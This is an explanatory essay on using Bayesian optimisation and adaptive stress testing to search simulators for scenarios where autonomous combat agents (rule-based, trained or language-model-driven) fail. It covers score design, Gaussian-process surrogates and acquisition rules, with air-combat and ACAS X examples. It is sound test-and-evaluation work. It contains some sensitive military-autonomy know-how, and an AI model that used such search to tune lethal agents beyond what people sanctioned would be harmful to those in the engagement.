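# Bayesian optimisation as a search for failures of autonomous combat agents in simulation, and the limits of such search

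## Simulated engagements, decision agents and the cost of testing them

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the highest or lowest value of something when each measurement takes a lot of time or resources. It fits a quick-to-compute statistical model to the measurements so far, uses that model to choose the next measurement, and repeats. Testers of autonomous combat agents use it to find situations in which an agent does badly. Each measurement is one run of a combat simulator, and the number of runs is limited.

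A decision agent is software that chooses actions in a fight, such as where to fly, when to attack and when to withdraw. An engagement simulation is a computer model of a fight between a few platforms, such as aircraft or vehicles, from a starting situation to an outcome. Many of the published examples come from air combat, partly because it is hard to study any other way. Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, point out that fights at missile range can rarely be observed, that historical data are scarce, and that flying is expensive and limited by airspace rules and a shortage of aircraft that resemble an opponent's.

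### One engagement from start to score

Their study used the Brazilian Air Force's Aerospace Simulation Environment, known by its Portuguese initials as ASA. In each run, two pairs of aircraft start outside each other's radar range and fly towards each other. Both pairs have orders to set up a patrol around the same point, so they are bound to meet. Software flies all four aircraft, and each carries four missiles with a range of up to 40 nautical miles.

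Before the run, the tester sets the scenario parameters, the values that define the fight. In this scenario they include the starting positions, the altitudes, and whether an aircraft carries a receiver that detects enemy radar. The simulator then runs the fight for twelve minutes of simulated time. The aircraft patrol, attack and withdraw, and one that detects an incoming missile turns hard and dives. A formula turns what happened into a score.

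The formula in this study adds three quantities, each between 0 and 1:

score = 0.2 × (share of missiles left) + 0.4 × (own closeness to the patrol point) + 0.4 × (average distance of the enemies from it)

The two distance terms follow S-shaped curves. The term for an aircraft's own distance is 0.99 at 8 kilometres from the patrol point and 0.01 at 12 kilometres. The curve is reversed for enemy aircraft. An aircraft with three of its four missiles left therefore scores about 0.94 if it is 8 kilometres from the point and both enemies are 12 kilometres from the point. It would score about 0.01 if it had no missiles left and was 12 kilometres from the point, with both enemies at 8 kilometres. Dantas and colleagues average this score from an aircraft's first move to attack until its first defensive manoeuvre.

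The index, which they describe as a probability of success, is a weighted sum whose weights subject-matter experts chose. It does not count successes and has no term for aircraft lost. A search for low index scores would find fights in which the patrol drifted or the enemy came close, which may not be the ones with the heaviest losses.

Military analysts build models at several scales, and the engagement is one of the smaller ones. Davis and Zeigler, in *Multi-resolution Modeling and Integrated Families of Models*, set out the usual four levels:

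| Level | What the model represents | Simulated time | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | A single weapon system or component, down to its parts and physics | Fractions of a second to seconds | Technical performance |
| Engagement | One or a few friendly platforms, each modelled individually | Seconds to minutes | Effectiveness of a system, such as probability of kill |
| Mission | A force of many platforms, partly lumped together | Minutes to hours | Effectiveness of a mission, such as the ratio of losses |
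| Campaign | Whole forces across a theatre of war, heavily lumped together | Days to weeks | Movement and depletion of forces |

A campaign model may use a single figure for kills per sortie, where an engagement model simulates each fight. Davis and Zeigler complain that such figures too often have no documented basis. They also warn against treating detail as one quantity. An aircraft model that tracks only position can't support a sensor model in which the aircraft's orientation affects whether radar detects it, because that also requires yaw, pitch and roll. Validation tests how well these models match reality, which is a separate problem from searching them.

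Analysts seldom write such a simulator from scratch. In the United States, many use the government-owned Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling (AFSIM). According to DSIAC (2023), a US defence information centre, AFSIM's main users are the Department of Defense's acquisition, operations analysis and research communities, and developers can extend the framework with their own plug-ins.

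### Rules, trained policies and language models

The aircraft in the Brazilian study are controlled by a finite state machine, a program that is always in exactly one of a short list of states: patrol, attack, withdraw, or evade a missile. Two continuously updated indices, one for the aircraft's offensive position and one for its vulnerability, guide the moves between states. The thresholds on those indices set how much risk the agent will accept before and after it fires. Other settings fix the distance at which it commits to an attack and the range at which it shoots. Anyone with the code can read these rules, but it is much harder to work out from them how the agent will behave against an opponent that reacts, so people run simulations.

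In reinforcement learning, the developer writes a reward instead of the tactics. The agent fights many simulated engagements, and a training algorithm adjusts its neural network so that actions which led to reward become more likely. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one such agent, built for a one-against-one dogfighting competition organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its developers trained several policies, each for a different part of a fight, and then a selector that switches among them. They report that the agent outperformed human experts in the simulator. *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2023) proposes the same general approach for combat at missile range, with the agent practising against copies of itself in the hope that it will find new tactics. For a tester, such tactics are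 also a risk, because nobody has reviewed them.

Language models are the newest kind of decision agent. In February 2026 Scout AI (2026), a Californian start-up, released film of a live test of its Fury system. A commander states an objective in ordinary language, and Fury directs a ground vehicle and several drones. Fury builds on existing large language models, according to OODA Loop, a news site that relayed a report by TechCrunch. Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, reports that a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters on the vehicles, and that one drone destroyed an unarmed truck.

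Jacobs writes that no human intervened in real time, while Scout AI states that the commander approves the plan before execution and that an operator supervises throughout. Both accounts can be true if the operator watched and had no reason to step in. A single film from the system's maker does not show how often the system fails. Jacobs also cites Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, on how hard it is to verify that such models behave reliably, and reports the company's estimate that the system needs at least another year of development before it is ready to deploy.

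The three kinds of agent work very differently internally, and institutions disagree on which of them to call artificial intelligence. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses in Virginia, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) recount that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center once asked acquisition programmes to report whether they involved AI. No programme replied, although by the centre's own count several hundred did involve it. Porter and colleagues therefore define the systems of concern by their function, as anything that makes decisions from information about its surroundings within the limits of a task. This definition includes both a state machine with four states and a language model.

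### Simulator and agent as a black box

A tester who treats a system as a black box sets its inputs and records its outputs without using any knowledge of its internal workings. Sometimes the tester has no choice. The weights of a neural network can in principle be inspected, but a tester cannot read the reasons for its decisions from them. The obstacle can also be legal. Porter and colleagues report that proprietary claims have already turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for the people testing them. The simulator is a further obstacle, because even when all its code is available, there is usually no equation that a tester could solve for the starting range at which the agent begins to lose.

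Porter and colleagues argue that black-box systems prevent testers from drawing inferences about scenarios they have not run. They want developers to design for transparency or, failing that, testers to work out early what drives the agent's decisions. Their objection is fair, and Bayesian optimisation does not remove it. The method does make predictions about scenarios that nobody has run, but it relies on an assumption to do so, typically that similar scenarios produce similar scores. Where the assumption holds, testers can learn a good deal about nearby scenarios from a few hundred runs. It can fail for a rule-based agent with sharp thresholds or a trained agent that switches between policies, because a small change in the starting range can lead the agent to choose a different manoeuvre and change the course of the fight.

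Under the black-box view, the search uses only the scenario parameters and the score, so a tester can use the same search on a state machine, a neural network or a language model. The usual steps of testing still apply. Porter and colleagues list these as identifying the system's tasks, the measurable outcomes, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and a set of test points that supports conclusions across those conditions. The search takes over part of the last step.

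### Why nobody tries every scenario

The obvious way to choose test points is a grid, which tests every combination of a few values of each scenario parameter. With five values for each of ten parameters, such as starting range, altitude, closing speed and sensor error, a grid needs 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 runs. At ten minutes a run, one machine would need about 186 years.

Even a thousand machines would take 68 days to finish the grid, and an eleventh parameter at five levels would extend that to most of a year. Repeating runs to average out chance would multiply the time again. The grid would still be coarse, because five evenly spaced values leave gaps of a quarter of each parameter's range. An agent that fails only inside one of those gaps would pass every test.

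Real studies can run far fewer simulations. Dantas and colleagues ran 3,729 at three times real time, which took about four minutes each and ten days in total. At that pace the ten-parameter grid would take about 74 years. They used Latin hypercube sampling instead, which divides each parameter's range into slices and spreads the runs across all of them. This is a sensible way to use a fixed number of runs when nothing is known about the results. But every run is chosen in advance, so if the first five hundred show the agent winning comfortably at long range and struggling at short range, the remaining three thousand or so are still spread across all ranges.

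The waste is serious when the failure region is small. If the agent fails in one ten-thousandth of the space of scenarios, a tester who draws 3,729 scenarios uniformly at random has about a 69 per cent chance of never hitting that region. Bayesian optimisation improves on those odds only if scores fall as scenarios approach the region. When a narrow failure region is surrounded by a broad area of easy wins, the scores nearby don't show the search which way to go.

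### Tuning, failure search and mapping

The same method serves three purposes, each of which needs different simulation runs. To make the rule-based fighter win, a developer varies its thresholds over a chosen set of scenarios and looks for the highest score. To find where it fails, a tester keeps the thresholds fixed, varies the scenario and looks for the lowest score. To map its performance, a tester also keeps the thresholds fixed but runs scenarios where the predicted score is still uncertain, including those where the fighter probably wins.

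Dantas and colleagues came closest to mapping, though they varied thresholds and starting conditions together and used no search. They used their runs to train a model that predicts the average index for a new engagement from seventeen facts known at its start. The predictions accounted for close to 80 per cent of the variation in the index, with a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Although the model was meant to advise a pilot on whether to engage, it suggests that a model needing little computation can predict much of what a far more demanding simulator would compute, at least on average. Such a model could still make large errors in the rare fights that matter when testing for failures.

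In defence analysis, optimisers are more familiar as tools for tuning than for finding failures. Ramirez and Thengvall (2024), in *Optimization and Analysis for Defense Simulation Models*, describe an optimiser that proposes input values, receives the simulator's response and proposes the next ones. They illustrate it with a notional AFSIM scenario in which an attacking force must hit every target with as few aircraft as possible. They also list other uses for such tools, including finding the inputs that lead to the worst performance and finding whole regions of good or bad results. Their optimiser keeps a set of good trial solutions and combines them into new ones, rather than using a Bayesian method. Ramirez and Thengvall both work for OptTek Systems, which sells this type of software, so there is reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat. But failure search uses the same loop, with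 the sign of the objective reversed.

Results from runs made for one purpose can mislead when used for another. If 40 of 200 runs in a failure search end in defeat, this does not mean the agent has a 20 per cent failure rate, because the search selects scenarios likely to end in defeat. Similarly, a developer who uses 200 runs to find good thresholds learns little about where the tuned agent loses.

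### Where the method came from

Bayesian optimisation grew out of work on global optimisation, the search for the best value of a function that may have many peaks. Harold Kushner published a method in 1964 for finding the highest point of a curve from noisy measurements, and Jonas Mockus developed the Bayesian approach from the 1970s on. Engineers had a similar problem with computer simulations, such as those of airflow over a wing, which could take hours to run. They fitted a faster approximation to a few runs and searched that instead, often using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty for each prediction. In 1998 Donald Jones, Matthias Schonlau and William Welch combined such a model with a rule for choosing the next run and called the algorithm efficient global optimization. Machine-learning researchers later used the approach to tune their training settings,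 and testers used it to search for the approach path or traffic scene that an automated system handles worst. In military simulation, Israelsen and colleagues applied the method to dogfights, in which the same starting situation can end in victory on one run and defeat on the next.

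## What counts as a failure point

Before a search can start, the tester has to decide what failure means. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) counts any violation of a written specification as a failure. For a combat agent, the specification might be a minimum score, or a rule such as never hitting a friendly aircraft. A failure point is a setting of the scenario parameters at which the agent scores below the minimum or breaks the rule. The failure region contains every failure point in the parameter range being searched.

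This leaves open whether the search should find the worst defeat, the defeat most likely to happen in real use, or the boundary between success and failure, or should estimate the overall probability of failure. These aims can lead to quite different scenarios.

### Four targets and their formulas

A setting x of the scenario parameters is a failure point if the agent's score there, score(x), is below the pass mark c. The failure region F is the set of all such points. The operational distribution p(x) gives the probability that a real engagement would have the setting x. The formulas below assume that the same setting always produces the same score, which is often untrue of combat simulations.

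| Target | Formula | What the tester must supply besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | The x that minimises score(x) | Nothing |
| Most likely failure | The x in F that maximises p(x) | Pass mark and operational distribution |
| Boundary | Every x with score(x) = c | Pass mark |
| Failure probability | The sum of p(x) over every x in F | Pass mark and operational distribution |

Take an invented agent with one scenario parameter, the starting range, and a pass mark of 0.5.

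| Starting range | Score | Share of real engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.10 | 2% |
| 20 km | 0.45 | 6% |
| 30 km | 0.70 | 30% |
| 40 km | 0.85 | 40% |
| 50 km | 0.40 | 15% |
| 60 km | 0.35 | 7% |

The agent fails at 10, 20, 50 and 60 kilometres. Its lowest score is at 10 kilometres, but only 2 per cent of engagements start there. The most likely failure is at 50 kilometres, where 15 per cent start. If the score changes steadily between neighbouring ranges, the boundaries between failure and success are at about 22 and 48 kilometres. The failure probability is 2 + 6 + 15 + 7 = 30 per cent.

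Repairing the agent at 10 kilometres would reduce the failure probability to 28 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the same repair at 50 kilometres. Lowering the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.38 would reduce the failure probability from 30 to 9 per cent without any change to the agent. The most likely failure would also move to 60 kilometres, while the lowest score would stay at the same distance as before.

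When a parameter can take any value within a range, p(x) is a density and the sum becomes an integral. Which failure counts as most likely then depends partly on how the tester expresses the parameter. A density over sensor error and a density over its logarithm can peak at different errors, even though both describe the same engagements and give the same failure probability.

### How the targets relate to each other

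Corso and colleagues use "falsification" to mean finding any failure at all. A common method is to minimise the score until it crosses the pass mark. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), such methods tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the failure region unexplored. In the example, a search that settled at 10 kilometres would miss the long-range failures, which make up most of the 30 per cent.

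Finding the most likely failure puts an upper bound on the probability of every other failure, as Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*. But the bound applies to each failure separately. In the example, the most likely failure accounts for 15 per cent of engagements, and all the failures together account for 30 per cent. With thousands of possible scenarios, the gap could be far larger. The bound is also invalid if the search has stopped at a failure that is only more likely than its neighbours, which Koren and colleagues warn can happen with their method.

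A search for the most likely failure has to look for low scores and high likelihood together, but the obvious way of combining them can miss that failure. One of two options that Corso and colleagues describe is to minimise score(x) − λp(x), where λ is a weight that the tester picks. In the example, any λ below about 2 returns the fight at 10 kilometres. Any λ above that returns the fight at 40 kilometres, the most common scenario, which the agent wins comfortably. No value of λ returns the fight at 50 kilometres, which is the most likely failure.

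The other option uses the score alone while the agent passes and switches to −p(x) when it fails. The four failures then get the values −0.02, −0.06, −0.15 and −0.07, the successes keep their positive scores, and the minimum is correctly at 50 kilometres. The weighted sum may still be easier to optimise, which is presumably why people use it.

The boundary, which engineers also call the limit state, is useful because it separates scenarios the agent passes from scenarios it fails, including ones nobody has run. Wang, Lin and Li (2015), in *Gaussian process surrogates for failure detection*, choose simulator runs to locate this boundary. An agent with sharp thresholds may jump from a score of 0.8 to 0.2 without scoring exactly c. The formula in the table then has no solution, and the boundary is where the jump happens.

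Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, deal with a similar difficulty. Their tests return only pass or fail, for example whether a neural network missed a runway in an image. They fit a model that predicts the chance of failure at each setting, and take the boundary to be where that chance is one half. They also argue that a tester who estimates the failure probability will find the most likely failure too, because the estimate requires mapping where the failures are. This seems right when there are enough runs to map them. But each target needs its own acquisition function, the rule that chooses the next run, so a tester with few runs may have to choose which target to pursue.

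### Adaptive stress testing

Starting values describe only the beginning of a fight. Wind, sensor noise and the opponent's moves keep varying after that, and a failure may occur only when several of them coincide. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) call these variations disturbances and present a method that searches for the most likely sequence of them that ends in failure.

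Let z₀, z₁ and so on be the states of the simulation at each time step, and x₀, x₁ and so on the disturbances. The problem is:

maximise p(x₀ | z₀) × p(x₁ | z₁) × … × p(xₙ | zₙ), subject to the final state being a failure

Here p(x₀ | z₀) is the likelihood of the disturbance x₀ when the simulation is in state z₀. Lee and colleagues insist on likelihood because in many settings a hostile enough environment can almost always produce a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane too late for any driver to avoid it. A search that ignored likelihood could keep returning that crash.

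One way to solve the problem is with reinforcement learning. Here the learner controls the disturbances in the environment, and the system under test stays fixed. At each step, the learner picks a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its likelihood as a reward. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the sequence with the highest total reward is also the most likely one. For example, two independent disturbances with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.05, and their logarithms, −0.69 and −2.30, add up to the logarithm of 0.05.

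The learner receives a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure and a penalty if it ends safely. The penalty equals the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failing, so it guides the search towards failure before any has been found. The bonus is the same however severe the failure is, so once the learner has found one, it tries only to find more likely ones.

The learner in their study used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbances and spends more runs on branches with high totals. This differs from Bayesian optimisation, but the definition of the target doesn't depend on the search algorithm.

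### The aircraft collision-avoidance study

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace the older TCAS. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. The miss distance was the distance between the aircraft when they were closest.

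For encounters between two aircraft, the team used a statistical model of US airspace, learned from radar data, to draw realistic starting positions likely to lead to a near collision. All the aircraft carried the same avoidance system, and their sensors had no noise. Simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, whose likelihoods came from the same statistical model.

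The team searched 100 encounters, with 2,000 iterations for each, and found a near collision in 18. In one of them, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X later reversed the instruction, too late to help. Other near collisions involved fast turns, pilots who first manoeuvred against the instruction, or an aircraft in level flight that suddenly accelerated towards the other as they were about to pass. Most had several causes.

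With three aircraft, the searches found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some exposed a design flaw. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and were told to keep the same vertical speed, so they approached each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it, which is some evidence that the search finds failures that matter to engineers.

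Plain random sampling found no near collisions with the same computing time. That is a strong result for the search, but, as with any failure search, the 18 per cent is not a failure rate. The other 82 encounters do not count as safe either, since the team could not tell whether a near collision was impossible from those positions or the search had missed it.

### Fights that no agent could win

A search for the lowest score will move towards scenarios that any agent would lose, such as a simulated fight that begins with one aircraft out of missiles and four opponents already within firing range. We learn nothing about the agent from these defeats. Lee and colleagues had the same problem with three aircraft. In one near collision, an aircraft had to avoid one neighbour below it and another closing from above, and they could not say whether any satisfactory way out existed.

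A tester can deal with this by running a reference agent through the same scenario. The quantity of interest becomes the gap:

gap(x) = score of the reference agent at x − score of the tested agent at x

Suppose the reference agent in the invented example scores 0.12 at 10 kilometres and 0.75 at 50 kilometres. The tested agent did about as well as the reference at 10 kilometres, where the gap is only 0.02. The gap at 50 kilometres is 0.35, so the defeat there deserves attention.

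Differential stress testing builds this comparison into the search. Lee and colleagues run the system under test and the reference system in two parallel simulators. The learner earns a bonus if the tested system fails and loses the same amount if the reference system fails. Its reward is also higher when the tested system comes close to failing and the reference system stays well clear. Both simulators receive the same random seeds, so the simulated pilots behave identically until the two systems give different advice. After that the encounters differ, and the systems are no longer compared in identical situations. The reward includes the likelihood of both sequences, which lowers the value of a failure that depends on a very unlikely escape by the reference system.

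The team searched 2,700 encounters for cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They kept the ten best paths from each, and 28 of the 27,000 paths contained a near collision. With the roles reversed, 39 did. The team describes this as 39.3 per cent more near collisions for TCAS, but that figure is too precise, because paths from the same encounter are probably similar. The 28 paths came from 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22. ACAS X did better by both measures, and much larger simulation studies also found that it cut the probability of a near collision, by between 17 and 54 per cent.

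ACAS X was the better system, but it still had failures that the older one avoided. It waits longer before issuing an instruction, which spares pilots many needless alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. An average would not have shown which situations the delay makes more dangerous.

With a weak reference agent, the method misses real failures, because a stronger agent might have won some of the fights that both agents lost. Several reference agents are better than one, since a win by any of them suggests that the fight was winnable. The comparison also misses any fault that the two agents share. If both fire on a friendly aircraft in the same circumstances, the gap may be zero, so the tester should drop the comparison for that kind of failure.

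### Possible in physics, absurd in practice

A simulator can start a fight with an enemy aircraft directly behind the agent, at short range, with neither side having noticed the other. This is physically possible, but it needs an explanation of how the enemy got there. Lee and colleagues raise the same doubt about one of the near collisions they report, which began with two aircraft in positions that may not be reachable in ordinary flight.

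The simplest remedy is to set limits on the parameters. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, searched for collisions between a car and a pedestrian at a crossing. They allowed the car to start between about 26 and 44 metres away and the pedestrian to start at up to 2 metres per second. Within those limits, they penalised each disturbance according to how far it was from its expected value, relative to normal variation. Corso and colleagues describe another approach, which penalises simulated drivers for breaking traffic laws.

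Likelihood penalties work only as well as the model that supplies the likelihoods. Although the ACAS X simulator used a model learned from a large body of radar data, it left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic, and so overestimated the likelihood of sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft. Records of air combat are scarce, so a tester will often have to build the operational distribution from expert judgement instead.

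In combat, an opponent who learns of a weakness has a reason to create the scenario that exploits it. A tactic that looks absurd to the tester may be unusual only because nobody has yet had a reason to try it. It is safer to exclude only what the opponent could not do and rank the rest by likelihood, because a search cannot find a failure that the tester has excluded.

### Winning while breaking a rule

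An agent may hit a friendly aircraft or a protected building while destroying its opponent. A score that counts only wins and losses records this as a success. *Adaptive Simulation-based Training of AI Decision-makers using Bayesian Optimization* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) lists eleven possible measures of a simulated dogfight, including survival, kills, weapons used and time spent in pursuit. None measures harm to a friendly or protected object. This hardly matters in a fight between two aircraft, but a tester who used the same measures in a scenario with friendly or protected objects nearby would miss such failures.

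If the tester only subtracts points for a violation, an agent can break a rule and still pass. For example, if an agent scores 0.9 for a win and loses 0.2 for hitting a friendly aircraft, it still passes with 0.7. The tester can instead make the rule a separate condition, so that the agent fails if it scores below c or breaks the rule.

Testers often write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must be true always, eventually or until some other event. Corso and colleagues give the example that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A single run can prove that a system violates a "never" rule.

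A pass/fail result for each rule gives a search little guidance, because a near miss gets the same result as a run in which nothing came close. Temporal logic offers a graded measure called robustness, which is positive when the agent keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it. If a rule requires impacts to stay at least 200 metres from a protected building, an impact at 250 metres has a robustness of +50 and one at 150 metres has −50. The search can then move from safe runs towards violations by seeking lower robustness. When there are several rules, one measured in metres may outweigh one measured in seconds unless the tester rescales them.

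### The time-to-kill score

Even a score that separates winning from losing correctly can send a search to the wrong defeats. The simulated dogfights of Israelsen and colleagues stopped after 300 seconds, or earlier if either fighter was destroyed. They tuned the blue fighter to minimise a score called time to kill, for which higher is worse:

- If the blue fighter survives, the score is the length of the engagement in seconds.
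- If it dies, the score is 600 minus that length.

A win after 10 seconds scores 10, a draw scores 300, death at 299 seconds scores 301, and death at 10 seconds scores 590. This is a reasonable design for tuning because it rewards quick wins and, among defeats, longer survival, so the optimiser can rank losing settings by how close they are to winning.

A failure search would look for the highest score instead, and would therefore favour quick deaths. This seriously distorts the ranking when the same scenario can end differently between runs. Suppose the fighter always dies at 290 seconds in one scenario, for an average score of 310. In another, it dies at 10 seconds in 60 per cent of runs and wins at 10 seconds in the rest, for an average of 0.6 × 590 + 0.4 × 10 = 358. The search would rank the second scenario as worse, although the fighter survives it in 40 per cent of runs and never survives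 the first. If the fighter died in only half the runs of the second scenario and won the rest, the average would be 300, the same as for a guaranteed draw.

A score above 300 means that the blue fighter died. But its task was to gain control of the area, and by that standard a draw, which scores exactly 300, is also a failure. Only scores below 300 would then count as passes.

A tester who cares most about reliable defeats can score each run 1 for a death and 0 for survival, and average the scores over repeated runs. The certain death at 290 seconds then scores 1.0 and the gamble scores 0.6. However, a narrow escape now scores the same as an easy win, so the search has less guidance in regions where the fighter always survives. Using the time to break ties between scenarios with equal death rates restores some of that guidance.

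## How Bayesian optimisation chooses the next simulation

A tester who has chosen a score and a range for each scenario parameter can start searching. Suppose that the aim is to find the lowest score, and again that the simulator returns the same score whenever it runs the same scenario. The search follows a loop:

1. Run the simulator on a small set of scenarios spread across the parameter ranges.
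2. Fit the surrogate model to all the scores so far.
3. Use the acquisition function to pick the most promising scenario that nobody has run.
4. Run the simulator on that scenario and add the score to the data.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the budget has run out or another stopping rule applies.

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes this loop for problems in which each measurement takes minutes or hours and the budget is typically a few hundred measurements. Frazier's version returns either the best point measured or the point where the surrogate predicts the best value. A tester looking for failures should normally report a scenario that the simulator has run, because developers can replay it, and a failure that is only predicted may not occur when the scenario is run.

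### The first runs and the last

The surrogate needs some data before it can guide the search. Most testers spread the first runs by Latin hypercube sampling, which Dantas and colleagues used for their whole study. With 20 runs, this method divides each parameter's range into 20 slices and places one run in each, whereas independent random draws would leave about seven slices empty on average. Because it spreads runs over each parameter separately, it can still miss a combination such as long range with high speed.

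A common rule is to start with ten runs per parameter. Israelsen and colleagues followed it in their dogfight study, using 20 initial runs for two parameters. They warn that a search with a poor initial sample can settle in one low-scoring area and never leave it. The number of initial runs needed depends on how smooth the score is and whether it varies in a similar way across the range, and the tester usually doesn't know either of these yet.

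Step 3 is itself an optimisation problem, but a quick one, because a computer can evaluate the surrogate thousands of times in the minutes that one engagement takes. The acquisition function usually has several peaks, so a program that climbs uphill from a single starting point may miss the highest. Israelsen and colleagues used the DIRECT algorithm (short for "dividing rectangles"), which splits the parameter space into boxes and keeps subdividing the ones that could contain the highest peak.

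They suggest stopping after a set number of runs or iterations, or when neither the best setting nor its score is changing much. The fixed limit is easier to defend, because a long stretch without a new low score may mean either that no worse scenario exists or that the search is stuck.

### The Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Here, each function is one way the agent's score could depend on the scenario. By definition, the scores at any finite set of settings have a joint normal distribution, so a mean for each setting and a covariance for each pair of settings specify the whole process.

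The tester supplies the mean and the covariance. Testers often standardise the scores, by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, and then assume a mean of zero everywhere. The surrogate then predicts average performance for settings far from any run. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the scores at settings x and x′. This covariance is normally high for similar scenarios and close to zero for very different ones.

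Suppose the simulator has run n scenarios. Write y for the column of their scores, K for the n × n table of kernel values between every pair of those scenarios, and k(x) for the column of kernel values between a new setting x and each of them. The surrogate's prediction for the score at x is a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the scores so far, in which runs similar to x usually count for more. The variance is k(x, x), its value before any data, minus the reduction due to the existing runs. If the scores are noise-free, the mean at a scenario already simulated equals the recorded score and the variance is zero. If they are noisy, the tester adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K, and the surrogate no longer passes exactly through every score.

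The formula for the variance does not include the scores y, so with a fixed kernel the surrogate's uncertainty depends only on which scenarios have been run. Its uncertainty about neighbouring scenarios is therefore the same after a very surprising score as after an expected one. Scores can affect the uncertainty only when the tester refits the kernel's settings.

The time to invert K grows with the cube of n, so doubling the number of runs makes the inversion take about eight times as long. For a few hundred runs, this is trivial compared with the time spent on simulation.

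### Kernels and length scales

Two common kernels are the squared-exponential and the Matérn 3/2. With r for the distance between two settings and a variance of 1, which suits standardised scores, they are:

squared-exponential: k = exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

Matérn 3/2: k = (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ)

The length scale ℓ sets how far apart two scenarios can be before one's score is of little use for predicting the other's.

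| Distance between scenarios | Squared-exponential | Matérn 3/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 length scales | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| 0.5 length scales | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 1 length scale | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 2 length scales | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 length scales | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The small differences between the kernels at short distances determine how rough a curve the surrogate can follow. Under the squared-exponential kernel, every possible curve can be differentiated any number of times, so its slope changes smoothly. This might suit an agent whose score falls gradually as its sensor error grows. Under the Matérn 3/2 kernel, the curve still has a slope everywhere, but the slope can change quickly from one setting to the next. This better describes a score that stays flat while the opponent is out of missile range and starts to fall soon after the opponent comes within range. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via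 Tempered Posteriors* (Li and Luo, 2026) presents the squared-exponential kernel as the limit of the Matérn family as the smoothness increases.

Israelsen and colleagues chose the Matérn 3/2 kernel because they did not expect measures of a dogfight to be smooth to higher orders. It seems the more sensible default for combat, but neither kernel allows for the jumps that an agent with sharp thresholds can produce.

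With several parameters, distance also depends on units. A difference of 10 kilometres in starting range and one of 10 metres per second in closing speed count equally in the distance, although the first may decide the fight and the second may hardly matter. Testers usually rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1. They can also give each parameter its own length scale, which can be very long for a parameter with no influence on the score, but they then have more settings to estimate from the same few runs.

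The usual way to set the length scale is to choose the value that makes the observed scores most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The quantity to maximise is:

log likelihood = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log |K| − (n/2) log 2π

The first term is higher when the length scale makes the observed scores unsurprising. The second is higher when the length scale is long, which requires scores at different settings to be similar. Frazier describes two methods that are more cautious. A tester can specify in advance which length scales are plausible and combine this information with the likelihood, or can average the predictions over many plausible length scales. Averaging usually widens the uncertainty, which is appropriate when nobody knows the right length scale.

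### Rules for choosing the next run

Acquisition functions choose the next scenario by considering both its predicted score and the uncertainty of that prediction. A tester who always ran the scenario with the lowest predicted score would keep returning to the neighbourhood of the worst fight found so far, while always running the most uncertain scenario would map the whole range but spend most runs on fights the agent wins easily.

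The lower confidence bound does so by subtraction:

LCB(x) = μ(x) − κσ(x)

The next simulation runs the scenario with the lowest bound. The tester chooses κ, and a larger value sends more runs to unexplored scenarios. At κ = 2, under the surrogate, the true score has about a 2 per cent chance of being below the bound. In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) analysed the equivalent rule for finding the highest value, which adds the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. They proved limits on how much such a search loses by trying inferior points.

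Expected improvement starts from a thought experiment. Imagine that one run remains, and that afterwards the tester must report the lowest score seen. A run at x lowers the current best score by best − score(x) if the new score is lower, and by nothing otherwise. The average of that amount under the surrogate's normal distribution is:

EI(x) = (best − μ)Φ(Z) + σφ(Z), with Z = (best − μ)/σ

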